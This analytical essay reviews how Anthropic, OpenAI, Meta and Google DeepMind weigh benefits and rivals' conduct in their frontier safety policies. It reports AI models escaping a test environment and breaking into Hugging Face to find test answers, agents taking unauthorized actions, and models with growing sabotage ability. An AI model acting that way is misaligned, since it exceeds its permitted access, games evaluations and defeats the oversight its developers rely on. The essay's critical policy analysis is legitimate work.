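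Even so, Anthropic thought its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'" and said it had raised the rating because of uncertainty. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that senior people at the company disagreed about the change. This detail comes from an unusual appendix containing a review of the draft by one of Anthropic's own models, Claude Mythos 5. The review described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic called the criticisms fair but went ahead without addressing them in more detail.

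The "low" and "very low" ratings differ only slightly. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its technical report on Mythos 5, changing the alignment risk rating from "low" to "very low" to match the main text. Seven weeks later, the Risk Report returned the rating to "low".

The most serious disclosure concerned the filters Anthropic uses to stop its models from helping people make biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not run on the platforms contractors use to help train and test its models. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the filters and the logging. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Many of the outside firms that hired them did not screen well enough to keep out someone who wanted to make a known type of weapon.

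Anthropic later used another Claude model to search every message these people had sent. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from deliberate safety tests, and 62 came from neither. Staff read those 62 and a sample of the tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased the danger in practice, but thinks the discovery makes it more likely that there are "other, similar issues unknown to us".

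The February report did not consider these platforms. The filters were off when Anthropic concluded that its work passed the cost-benefit test, and it now says that the biological risk at the time was "low" rather than "very low". Anthropic deserves credit for the correction, which also shows how easily an error about the safeguards can enter a calculation that depends almost entirely on the risk being small.

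Anthropic's reasoning about new kinds of weapons also changed. In February, it wrote that its models lacked the ability to "significantly help" capable teams develop weapons far worse than COVID-19. According to The Next Web, it acknowledged in August that its models may give relevant groups significant help, but said they did not meet the threshold it had adopted in May, which requires that a model be able to replace scarce experts. The models would not necessarily have crossed the old threshold, which covered only more destructive weapons. Anthropic also placed filters on biology questions for Mythos 5 that thezvi describes as "draconian".

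### Nobody outside has formally reviewed the benefits

METR's review of the February report covers only automated research. It assesses five claims about capabilities and risk, but not the cost-benefit conclusion.

The policy's rules for external review do little to correct this. When Anthropic commissions a full external review, the reviewer must consider whether the report contains enough information, whether its reasoning is sound, and how Anthropic could reduce the risks further. The reviewer must also explain any disagreement with the report's "key claims", which could include the claim about benefits, but the policy does not direct the reviewer to examine the benefits. An expert in biological weapons or AI sabotage may also have no particular skill in estimating how much a company benefits society.

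Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has had the power to request an external review since April 2026, but it had not requested one for the August report by the time it was published. Commentators therefore had to work from the public version. The commentator thezvi thinks several of the claimed benefits have merit, but that they fall "far short" of what the company's supporters had hoped for and that Anthropic "cannot be objective" about the conclusion. He also considers the question open, since much depends on how Anthropic uses its position later. Part of the claimed benefit is hard for any outside reviewer to assess because it lies in future decisions that nobody can check yet.

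### When Anthropic held back

Anthropic has sometimes decided against releasing a model. In its August report, it disclosed a system called Model 2, somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, and said it had no plans to release it. On a test made from problems that Anthropic's researchers had already solved, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks a model scoring 85% could replace its research staff.

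Anthropic's decision not to release Model 2 is weak evidence of restraint. As Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic described the model as one of many exploratory versions that it never intended to release. It also uses the model "heavily" for programming and other internal work, after an initial trial in more closely controlled settings. Keeping the model private removes the danger of misuse by customers, but leaves the dangers of sabotage and automated research inside the company. Because the public can't use the model directly, any benefit to the world has to come through Anthropic's own research and its position in the industry. The case for accepting the model's risks therefore depends entirely on the company-wide argument.

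A pause in training is better evidence. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents disclosed in late July. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams and stopped work on new product features. Each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its normal work.

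Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were slowing some releases and pausing some training, but that "neither is stopping". The leading companies prefer to call this "pacing" and signed a joint letter on pacing the frontier.

Even in a partial pause, a company that interrupts training and stops work on new features risks losing customers to rivals. Taking that risk is hard to explain if the company cares only about staying ahead.

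The pause shows that Anthropic is willing to hold back, but the benefit clause did not require it to. Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, even if its policy does not require it. Under the policy, Anthropic has until mid-February 2027 to publish its next Risk Report. It could use that report to explain what benefits were lost because of the pause and why the reduction in risk was worth it. That comparison would be more informative than those in either report so far.

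### Could the answer have been no?

On the evidence in the reports, someone could reasonably have reached the opposite conclusion. But the way Anthropic framed the question made that unlikely.

The main problem is that it compared a world with Anthropic at the frontier to a world without it. Few decisions about a model present that choice, because a developer can usually also wait, add safeguards or restrict access. Suppose, with invented figures, that Anthropic's presence at the frontier saves 10,000 lives a year, and that releasing a new model immediately would cause 3,000 expected deaths. A three-month delay would reduce the expected deaths to 1,000, but would also mean 500 fewer lives saved. Waiting is better by 1,500 lives, but a test that only compares total benefits with total risks would still approve the immediate release, because 10,000 is more than 3,000.

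Like the policy, the reports set no limit on acceptable risk. Their risk ratings have no published numerical boundaries, and thezvi found no strict definition separating "very low", "low" and "medium". When some ratings rose in August, readers could not tell how much closer Anthropic had come to failing its own test.

A rough calculation would have been possible in at least one area. According to thezvi, Anthropic's August report put the chance of a catastrophe from a new biological weapon at no more than about 1 in 50 per decade, or 0.2% a year, with other estimates as low as 1 in 20,000 per decade. Anthropic expected such a weapon to do at least ten times as much damage as COVID-19. It calculated that a 1% annual chance of a COVID-sized disaster could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. A 0.2% annual chance of a disaster ten times as bad would therefore mean about twice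 as much expected damage.

If Anthropic's models increased that chance by one-hundredth of its value, their share would be several billion dollars a year. At the bottom of the range, it would be 400 times smaller. These figures are far too uncertain to be conclusive, and Anthropic did not use them to estimate its own contribution. But they show that a risk that sounds low can still require a substantial benefit to justify it. Anthropic gave no comparable figure for the benefits.

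None of this makes the two reports an abuse of the clause. The policy calls for Anthropic to explain its belief, and Anthropic did, while also disclosing mistakes that made its case look worse. If the direct risks are as small as Anthropic thinks, they are probably worth taking. Acceleration is the harder problem, because the success that gives Anthropic influence over safety practices and government policy also pushes its rivals to move faster. Anthropic counted the influence as a benefit and treated the acceleration as a caveat, although it did not know whether the effect was good or bad, or how large it was.

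## OpenAI's clause for lowering safeguards when a rival does

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no clause that lets benefits justify a serious risk, but since April 2025 OpenAI has reserved the right to lower its safeguards if another developer builds or releases an equally dangerous model with weaker protection. The conditions for doing so are stricter than those in Anthropic's former footnote on rivals. However, OpenAI can also take rivals into account in ordinary release decisions, where these conditions don't apply.

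### From a fixed rating to a judgement

In the first version of the framework, OpenAI (2023) tracked four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomous model behaviour. It rated each low, medium, high or critical, both before and after safeguards. OpenAI could release a model only if every rating after safeguards was "medium" or below, and could develop it further only if every rating was "high" or below.

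Under this rule, OpenAI could not release a model that still rated "high" risk with its safeguards on, even if a competitor was already selling a more dangerous one.

The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), has two capability thresholds instead. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It reaches Critical if it creates a new kind of threat. OpenAI can release a High model once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A Critical model also needs such safeguards during development.

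OpenAI also stopped rerunning its capability tests on the safeguarded model to see whether the rating had fallen. It now calls that method flawed and assesses each safeguard separately. The new method is probably better, because a model that refuses dangerous requests in a test may still comply when an attacker persists. But "medium" was a level on a published scale, while the meaning of "sufficiently" can change with circumstances, including what rivals do.

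### The conditions in section 4.3

Section 4.3, "Marginal risk", applies when another frontier developer develops or releases a High or Critical system without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI may then adjust the safeguards it requires in that capability area, subject to four conditions.

OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done before lowering its safeguards, but the clause doesn't specify what evidence would be enough. OpenAI can test a released model by buying access, but an unreleased one is much harder to check. The clause also covers rivals that only "develop" a dangerous system, although OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), mentions only releases. The difference matters because outside attackers usually can't switch to a model that a rival hasn't released.

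To lower its safeguards under this clause, OpenAI must assess that doing so "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", but it gives no figure for a meaningful increase. It presumably measures the increase from the level of risk after the rival has acted, since its reason for the clause is that the rival has already raised the baseline. The test also leaves out attacks that would kill, say, 200 people, because they fall outside OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

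If OpenAI lowers its safeguards under this clause, it must say so publicly, but it does not have to name the rival or publish its risk assessment.

To avoid "a race to the bottom on safety", OpenAI must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to show that they are. This gives outsiders something to check, but safeguards can't all be ranked on a single scale. One company's model may refuse more dangerous requests while another company is better at catching the users who make them.

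Unlike Anthropic under its old footnote, OpenAI has to assess how much risk it would add, and it cannot sink to the rival's level.

OpenAI still decides for itself whether to lower its safeguards. Its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, makes recommendations, but the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision. The same leadership appoints the group's members and can decide without them. The board can reverse a decision, but no one outside the company has to approve it.

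### Counting rivals without the conditions

Section 4.2, which covers ordinary release decisions, lists what the Safety Advisory Group considers when it judges whether safeguards are good enough: the model's capabilities, the associated risks, the safeguards and their effectiveness, and "the baseline risk from other deployments". To assess that baseline, the group reviews other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds and any public evidence of their safeguards.

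Suppose the group would normally reject a set of safeguards as too weak. A rival then releases a similar model with little protection, and the group decides that the same safeguards now "sufficiently minimize" the risk because OpenAI's model would add little to it. OpenAI could say that it had applied its usual standard and adjusted nothing. None of the conditions in section 4.3 would then apply, so OpenAI would not have to acknowledge a change, rigorously confirm the rival's conduct or keep its safeguards above the rival's.

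In its change log, OpenAI describes a "focus on marginal risk, including the context of other systems available on the market", which suggests that rivals matter in ordinary decisions too. Section 4.3 deals specifically with careless rivals, so one could argue that it alone governs any reduction in safeguards because of them, and that section 4.2 only helps the group estimate risk accurately, but OpenAI does not say so.

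OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, including any decisive context. If it fully kept that promise, readers would learn when a rival's model was the deciding factor. However, it may summarise or redact these disclosures, and it does not have to label the result as a reduction in safeguards. The stricter clause therefore constrains OpenAI mainly when the company itself decides that the clause applies.

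### From level 90 to level 61

Suppose a careful developer stops 90% of serious misuse attempts, and a rival releases an equally capable model with safeguards that stop only 60%. If the careful developer only had to remain more protective than the rival, it could drop to 61%, and the least careful company would determine how far everyone else could lower their safeguards.

Whether the condition on overall risk prevents this depends on how attackers choose their models. The table shows what happens if 100 attackers each make one attempt.

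| Where the attackers go | Successes at level 90 | Successes at level 61 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 use the rival's model | 40 | 40 | None |
| 90 use the rival's, 10 use the careful developer's | 37 | 39.9 | 8% |
| 50 use each | 25 | 39.5 | 58% |

If every attacker finds the weaker model, the careful developer's safeguards stop nobody, so the condition allows lowering them. If attackers use whichever model they already have, lowering the safeguards causes a large increase, and the condition should forbid it. The middle case depends on whether 8% is "meaningful", which OpenAI leaves open. A company that wants to relax its safeguards therefore has an incentive to assume that attackers switch easily.

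The condition gets weaker when several developers use it in turn. Suppose 50 attackers still use the rival's model, but the other 50 are divided equally among five careful developers at level 90, giving 25 successes at the start. When the first careful developer drops to 61, it adds 2.9 successes, an increase of 11.6%. The second also adds 2.9, but the total is already 27.9, so the increase is only 10.4%. By the fifth developer, the increase is 7.9%.

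If each company treats an increase below 12% as insignificant, all five can lower their safeguards. Total successes then rise from 25 to 39.5, an increase of 58%. An increase that large would presumably have stopped a single developer serving all 50 attackers. Each reduction also raises the baseline, so the next one looks smaller.

In this example, OpenAI's requirement to remain above its rival stops the slide at 61. But if a newcomer released a model at level 40, the floor would drop to 41, even if most of the industry were still at 90, because one careless developer is enough to trigger the clause. Other companies' policies may have no such floor.

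The first row of the table also leaves out a longer-term harm. Suppose all the careful developers drop to 61 because attackers prefer the rival anyway, and the rival later improves to 90. The attackers then move to the developers at 61, and 39 of them succeed. If those developers had stayed at 90, only 10 would have succeeded. OpenAI's clause partly addresses this, because OpenAI would have to rise above 90 again to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. But the clause sets no deadline, and rebuilding safeguards takes time.

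The clause also doesn't distinguish between misuse and a model acting on its own. If OpenAI's model escapes a test environment and attacks someone, the availability of another company's model doesn't reduce the harm to the victim.

### No known use of the clause

OpenAI does not appear to have publicly invoked section 4.3. Public acknowledgement is one of that section's conditions, so using the section secretly would breach the policy. Reliance on section 4.2 would be harder to detect.

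The release of GPT-6 Astra would have been an obvious occasion to invoke the clause. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a two-week pause in some training after a separate incident in which OpenAI models had broken into another company's systems.

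On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical designation, the company's first. OpenAI based its case for release on its own safeguards. In one set of tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither *Path to Astra* nor OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model two days later, appeals to a rival's conduct.

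OpenAI accepted delays and strengthened its protections when it might have looked for a careless competitor to cite, which counts in its favour. But it's not clear that any rival's model would have met the conditions, so the episode is weak evidence of how OpenAI would behave if one did.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A disagreement in February 2026 about whether a required safeguard applied shows how OpenAI reads its own policy when the wording is contested. The disagreement did not concern benefits or rivals.

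OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it was the first model the company treated as High for cybersecurity. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had skipped safeguards meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work. Because California's Senate Bill 53 makes frontier safety policies binding, the group argued that OpenAI had also broken the law.

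OpenAI replied that these safeguards were needed only when a model had high cyber ability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It said the model had not demonstrated such autonomy. It also called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had used the model's safety report to clarify the intent.

The Preparedness Framework uses the phrase "in conjunction with" in a column that describes the risks of a High cyber model. But in the next column, which lists the safeguards, OpenAI requires protection against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" without mentioning autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, said the text didn't look ambiguous to him.

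On the wording alone, the critics have the better argument. But OpenAI's reading has some basis, because the risk description explains why the safeguard exists and a separate table mentions a misalignment report under the heading "long-range autonomy".

The two readings are also closer than they seem. An appendix lets OpenAI address misalignment by showing that a model lacks the ability to act autonomously, so good evidence of limited autonomy might have been enough even if the critics were right. The readings differ in the burden of proof. The critics' reading requires OpenAI to make a case that the model is not autonomous enough to be dangerous, while under OpenAI's reading the safeguard applies only once the model has displayed that much autonomy.

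The evidence was mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, up from 8 for the previous Codex model, and OpenAI wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But the model solved none of the challenges when Irregular, a security company, tested it on multi-stage cyber operations. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that the model was better at sabotage than earlier ones, although its tests covered only short tasks. Apollo warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments that depend mainly on a model's inability to do harm.

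OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and expert judgement. But when it faced similar uncertainty about cyber ability, it applied the High safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. If it had been equally cautious about autonomy, it would probably have applied the disputed safeguards too.

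OpenAI plausibly stretched a term here, but no breach has been proven. It published its interpretation with the model, so it did not hide what it was doing. But it could have amended the ambiguous text before release, as the Midas Project pointed out. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

The argument resumed in July, after two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. In Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models…* (2026), the founder of the Midas Project argued that these models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. The incident shows why it is risky to wait for a model to demonstrate autonomy, since the model may do so by causing an accident.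 It doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability five months earlier.

California later sued under unfair-competition and nuisance law over the Hugging Face attack. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". Its allegations about the July attack do not settle the February dispute.

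### Critics and defenders of the 2025 version

Much of the criticism of the 2025 framework concerned other changes. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) led with the removal of persuasion from the tracked dangers, and thezvi found OpenAI's reasons for the removal unconvincing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. Dropping a category affects safeguards more than section 4.3 does. Under the 2023 rule, a "high" persuasion rating would have blocked a release, but OpenAI now handles persuasion through its usage rules and other measures outside the framework.

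The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes the new version as clearer about how tests and safeguards fit together, and praises its attention to misaligned models inside the company. But it concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI generally doesn't specify how confident it must be that its safeguards work. Without a required level of confidence, it is also hard to tell when OpenAI has lowered its standard in response to a rival.

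The Midas Project objects that companies write the standards they are judged by. Its *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports a pattern of commitments giving way when they conflict with releasing a model. The evidence includes the Codex case, which OpenAI disputes.

The best defence of the clause is that safeguards burden the developer and its legitimate users, largely for nothing if attackers switch to a rival's model. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring of models in training and testing adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the activity it monitors. It also warned that Astra's protections would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including that of people defending computer systems.

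OpenAI can also argue that a clause with published conditions is better than none. It calls the framework a "living document", and its leadership can rewrite the safeguards at any time, subject to the board. Section 4.3 at least commits OpenAI to announce a reduction and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. But section 4.2 weakens this defence because it allows OpenAI to reach much the same result without meeting those conditions.

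### The Frontier Governance Framework and the promised rewrite

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets its obligations under California's law and the European Union's code of practice for AI. The new document does not repeat or repeal section 4.3. When announcing it, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, so the competitor clause is still in force.

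Under the newer document's release rule, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further measures sufficiently reduce that risk. OpenAI must also record why it considers the risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that justification. The document has no express exception for cases where a rival is careless.

On a strict reading, this limits section 4.3. OpenAI could meet all four conditions for lowering its safeguards and still be unable to release the model because the remaining risk was too high. The newer framework also covers smaller disasters, including single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Lowering safeguards might considerably increase the risk of an incident that kills a hundred people, even if it adds little to the risk of one that kills thousands.

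But OpenAI sets no numerical limit for acceptable risk here either. The text doesn't rule out OpenAI deciding that a risk is acceptable because rivals already pose it.

Outsiders have had little chance to see how OpenAI applies the new rule. The company says it reviews "risk tiers", from one to three, when deciding whether to accept a risk. In September, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the company had published no tiers for any of its major models since May, including Astra. The Midas Project again alleged a violation, and OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. OpenAI had assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework, which has no separate category for loss of control.

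OpenAI plans to revise the Preparedness Framework as well. In the April 2025 version, it wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical capability. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that a rewrite was under way. Astra reached Critical capability before the update, and when OpenAI announced this on 1 September, its *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 version. No replacement appears to have followed, so OpenAI released its first Critical model under a framework that describes in detail only the safeguards for High models.

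## Benefit wording at Meta, Google DeepMind, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon

Meta, Google DeepMind and Microsoft mention benefits in their current policies, but only Google DeepMind clearly lets benefits justify a risk that its ordinary rules would not allow. Meta removed the sentence about when it would weigh benefits, and Microsoft requires benefits in addition to low risk. xAI and Amazon have no benefit clause.

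### Meta's 2025 framework

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)*, published in February 2025, classified models by how much they would help someone carry out a "threat scenario". A threat scenario is a chain of events that could lead to a catastrophe, such as a small group making a known biological weapon.

A model was "moderate" if it gave no significant help with carrying out a scenario. Meta could release these models. A model was "high" if it helped significantly but did not enable anyone to carry out a whole scenario. The rule for these models was "Do not release", and only a core research team could have access. A model was "critical" if it would "uniquely enable" a scenario and Meta could not mitigate the risk in the planned form of release. The rule for critical models was "Stop development".

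Both rules were less final than they sound. Meta planned to add safeguards to a model rated high until the risk was moderate, and could presumably then release it. If a model was rated critical, Meta would pause development and check whether another barrier stood between the scenario and the catastrophe. If it found one, it would add that barrier to the framework as a new scenario, and the model's rating could drop to high. Meta could therefore end the pause by revising its own policy. If it found no barrier, it would not resume development until it had identified adequate safeguards.

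Under the benefit clause, Meta would "take into account both potential risks and benefits" when deciding how to develop and release models "below the critical threshold". Since Meta could not release high-risk models, benefits could at most affect how it developed them. The clause mattered mainly for moderate-risk models, which Meta was free to release anyway. For example, it could lead Meta to publish a model's weights instead of offering the model only inside its own products.

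However, the line between moderate and high risk was a matter of judgement. Meta wrote that science could not yet provide "definitive quantitative metrics for uplift", so senior decision-makers approved the final assessment. The people who hoped for a model's benefits could therefore also influence whether it was rated high-risk.

In its benefits section, Meta called measuring benefits "an imperfect science", because benefits and harms appear over different periods and benefits such as faster research are hard to value. Even where a benefit has a dollar value, Meta saw "an element of subjective judgement" in deciding how much it matters to society. The section offers no method for making that judgement and does not require Meta to publish it. This is a good reason to exclude the most dangerous models from such weighing, as the 2025 framework did.

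### A competitor clause hidden in a definition

Meta's 2025 framework had no explicit competitor clause, but its definitions had a similar effect. The glossary defined a model as critical only if a threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model". If a rival already offered a model that could enable the same scenario, Meta's model would not be critical, however dangerous it was.

Rivals' models could also remove a whole type of catastrophe from Meta's framework. The framework covered only "net new" outcomes, meaning those that nobody could bring about "with existing tools and resources". An outcome arguably stopped being new once a rival's model made it possible. Unlike OpenAI's competitor clause, these definitions did not require Meta to disclose that it was relying on a rival's model to exclude an outcome.

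### What changed in April 2026

Meta replaced the framework on 7 April 2026 with version 2, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. The main changes point in different directions.

| | February 2025 | April 2026 | Effect on Meta's freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule for critical models | "Stop development" | "Develop with Mitigations" | Wider |
| Rule for high models | "Do not release" | "Deploy with mitigations" | Somewhat wider |
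| Main test | "Uniquely enable" for critical models, significant uplift for high ones | "Substantially contribute" | Narrower, especially for critical models |
| Baseline for a "net new" catastrophe | Existing tools and resources | The same, but without general-purpose AI | Narrower |
| Safeguards needed to resume work on a critical model | Identified | Defined, implemented and validated | Narrower |
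| Access to dangerous models | A few experts or a core research team | "Heightened access controls" | Wider |
| Weighing of benefits | Below the critical threshold | No stated range | Unclear |

The new test is considerably stricter. To "substantially contribute", a model only has to be "a material factor" in the outcome, so the existence of a similar model elsewhere is no longer enough to rule this out. A model is now critical if merely continuing to develop it could contribute substantially to a threat scenario. It is also critical if releasing it would uniquely enable a scenario and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned form of release. Meta kept the old wording about uniquely enabling a scenario only in this second test, and dropped the sentence about scenarios that would not occur without the model.

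Rivals can still affect the result through the way Meta measures a model's contribution. Suppose, with invented figures, that a group has a 5% chance of making a weapon with textbooks and the internet, 40% with a rival's model, and 45% with Meta's. Meta's model adds 40 percentage points compared with a world without AI, but only 5 compared with a world that contains the rival's model. Meta uses the first baseline to decide which catastrophes its framework covers. But its glossary describes uplift studies, which test how much a model helps people, as comparing the model's users with a control group that has "existing AI models". In this example, such a study would find an increase of only 5 percentage points.

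The list of dangers also became broader in some ways and narrower in others. Meta added loss of control, meaning that people can no longer direct, modify or shut down an AI system. In 2025, its main scenario for a cyberattack on a company required the model to defeat a fully patched, well-defended network. Now the model only has to defeat defences typical of that kind of network, which is easier. But the attack must also cause large-scale casualties or significant financial loss, which the old wording did not expressly require.

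Version 2 also covers more models. The 2025 glossary defined frontier AI as models that exceed the most advanced ones available, although the introduction also included models that match them. The new definition includes any model trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, even if it is less advanced than its rivals. It also includes any model that is probably at least as advanced as one that Meta has already found dangerous without safeguards.

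### How much looser are the new rules?

For high models, the change is smaller than it looks from the labels. Meta may release one only if validated safeguards reduce the risk to "that of a moderate or lower model". The 2025 framework also required Meta to reduce the risk to moderate, but it treated withholding the model as the normal outcome, whereas the new one treats release as normal once the safeguards work. That may affect how hard people at Meta look for reasons to wait, even if a model with ineffective safeguards fails under both versions.

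The rule for critical models is harder to interpret because Meta states it in two ways. The table of thresholds allows further development "only if catastrophic risks are within acceptable levels", without defining "acceptable". The text below the table allows it only if Meta has completed its risk assessments and validated safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. Meta adds there that the security such a model needs is "functionally incompatible with continued active development". Under the second version, "Develop with Mitigations" still means stopping development until the safeguards work.

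The text is more specific than the table, so it should prevail. But the table requires "moderate or lower" risk for releasing a critical model and only "acceptable" risk for developing it. An executive who wanted to keep training could argue that Meta chose different words to set different standards. Meta could remove the ambiguity by repeating the stricter wording in the table.

Much then depends on what safeguards must do to make a model "moderate". Meta now publishes some figures, which is an improvement on 2025. A model is provisionally rated "high" if it solves at least 75% of simple hacking challenges in any category, with ten attempts at each. The burden of proof is then on Meta, which will not deploy the model in that form until it has run harder tests.

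Other figures are less demanding. One of Meta's example release criteria uses a test of whether a model refuses questions that could help someone develop biological weapons. The model must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time when testers use a typical set of tricks to get around its safeguards. A model could therefore meet this criterion while giving unsafe answers to up to 60% of such questions under those conditions. Meta may demand more of a more capable model and also requires evidence from other tests, but the strength of a strictly worded limit still depends on the tests used to show that a model has met it.

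Meta's announcement, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), calls the new version "more rigorous". That is fair for the capability tests, the range of risks and the reporting, but not for the replacement of two prohibitions with two conditional permissions, which Meta listed openly in its change log. Meta announced the framework on 8 April together with a safety report on Muse Spark, a new model. The timing would count against Meta if it knew that the old rules would have blocked Muse Spark, but publishing the two together does not establish that.

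### What the benefits section does now

Meta deleted the sentence that limited the weighing of benefits to models below the critical threshold, and the change log does not mention the deletion. The benefits section is almost unchanged and still includes the admission about subjectivity. It ends with Meta's belief that "considering both benefits and risks" in development and deployment decisions can preserve the benefits while keeping risk at "an appropriate level".

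The deletion can be read as allowing benefits to count at every level. Someone defending continued work on a critical model could cite the benefits section and argue that a risk is "acceptable" if the benefits are large enough. The 2025 text would have ruled out that argument.

The other reading is that the weighing of benefits no longer has any effect, because the sentence that put it into practice is gone. The remaining section states a belief and contains no instruction to approve or refuse anything. The release rules for high and critical models depend only on reducing the risk, so a large benefit cannot satisfy them. Benefits would then matter only for moderate models, where Meta says final decisions "may also consider additional factors" outside the framework.

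The second reading is stronger for release, because a specific condition should override a general statement of belief. It is also stronger for development if the text prevails over the table. But readers should not have to compare two frameworks and a change log to work this out. Meta would lose nothing by restoring the deleted sentence if it still agrees with it.

The question matters more because few people decide it. In 2025, an unnamed "leadership team" approved releases. Now the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, who works under that officer, assign each model's pre-safeguard risk level. One passage in the framework lets either executive approve deployment, while another requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. The two executives also confirm changes to the framework. Employees can report violations anonymously, but the reports go to the same two executives and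 the company's internal governance function.

By naming the decision-makers, the new version makes it clear whom to hold responsible, which the old version did not. Meta also promises a "preparedness report" for each frontier release, with its evaluation results, the remaining risk and its reasons for deploying the model. If benefits were decisive, they should appear among those reasons, although Meta does not expressly require the report to discuss them.

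### Google DeepMind: benefits of publishing the weights

Google DeepMind's benefit clause concerns open release, in which a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (17 April 2026) sets two main conditions for releasing a model that has crossed a misuse threshold. Safeguards must bring the remaining risk to "an acceptable level", and the weights must be secure enough.

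Google can meet the security condition by applying the recommended level of security or by judging that another level is adequate, for instance because it matches the protection of similar models. It can also decide that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks". The policy sets no upper limit on the risk that benefits may outweigh and gives no method for the comparison.

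Google would need some exception like this to publish the weights of such a model, since nobody can protect published weights from theft. The exception also leaves the condition on safeguards in place, which should be hard to meet because, as Google warns, releasing weights may allow people to remove the safeguards.

When Google judges whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, it may consider other publicly available models. If they are "similarly capable and have few mitigations", Google reasons that its own release probably adds little risk. Suppose another company has already published a model that helps people make biological weapons, and Google wants to publish a similar one. Google could call the added risk low because of the other model and waive the security condition because of the benefits, which would meet both conditions with hardly any working protection.

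That could be the right decision if the two models are equivalent. But Google DeepMind does not accept the verification and disclosure duties in OpenAI's competitor clause. It treats the comparison as one of several considerations, and readers may never learn how much it mattered.

Google is more careful about the baseline when it sets its misuse thresholds. It compares a model with a world without generative AI, so a rival's release cannot stop a Google model from crossing a threshold. Google considers rivals only later, when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It does not list rivals' safeguards as a consideration for models that could accelerate AI research or act against their developers' wishes. OpenAI's competitor clause does not separate these risks from misuse.

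The benefit clause covers those models too. One of the thresholds is the ability to fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost. For models at that threshold, Google recommends the fourth of RAND's five security levels and warns that unrestricted access "could be catastrophic". Under the clause, Google could still forgo that security if it judged that the benefits of publishing the weights outweighed the risks.

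Google also weighs the downsides of caution when it writes its rules. It recommends a lower level of security for models with dangerous hacking abilities, partly because stronger protection would impose "costs to innovation". It publishes this reasoning before it has a particular model to defend.

If Google cannot make the risk acceptable, it may not deploy the model outside the company. The safeguards condition for misuse does not apply to internal use or further development, so a model too dangerous to release may stay in use at Google if its weights are secure enough. When such a model poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", Google "aims" to inform governments where this would help.

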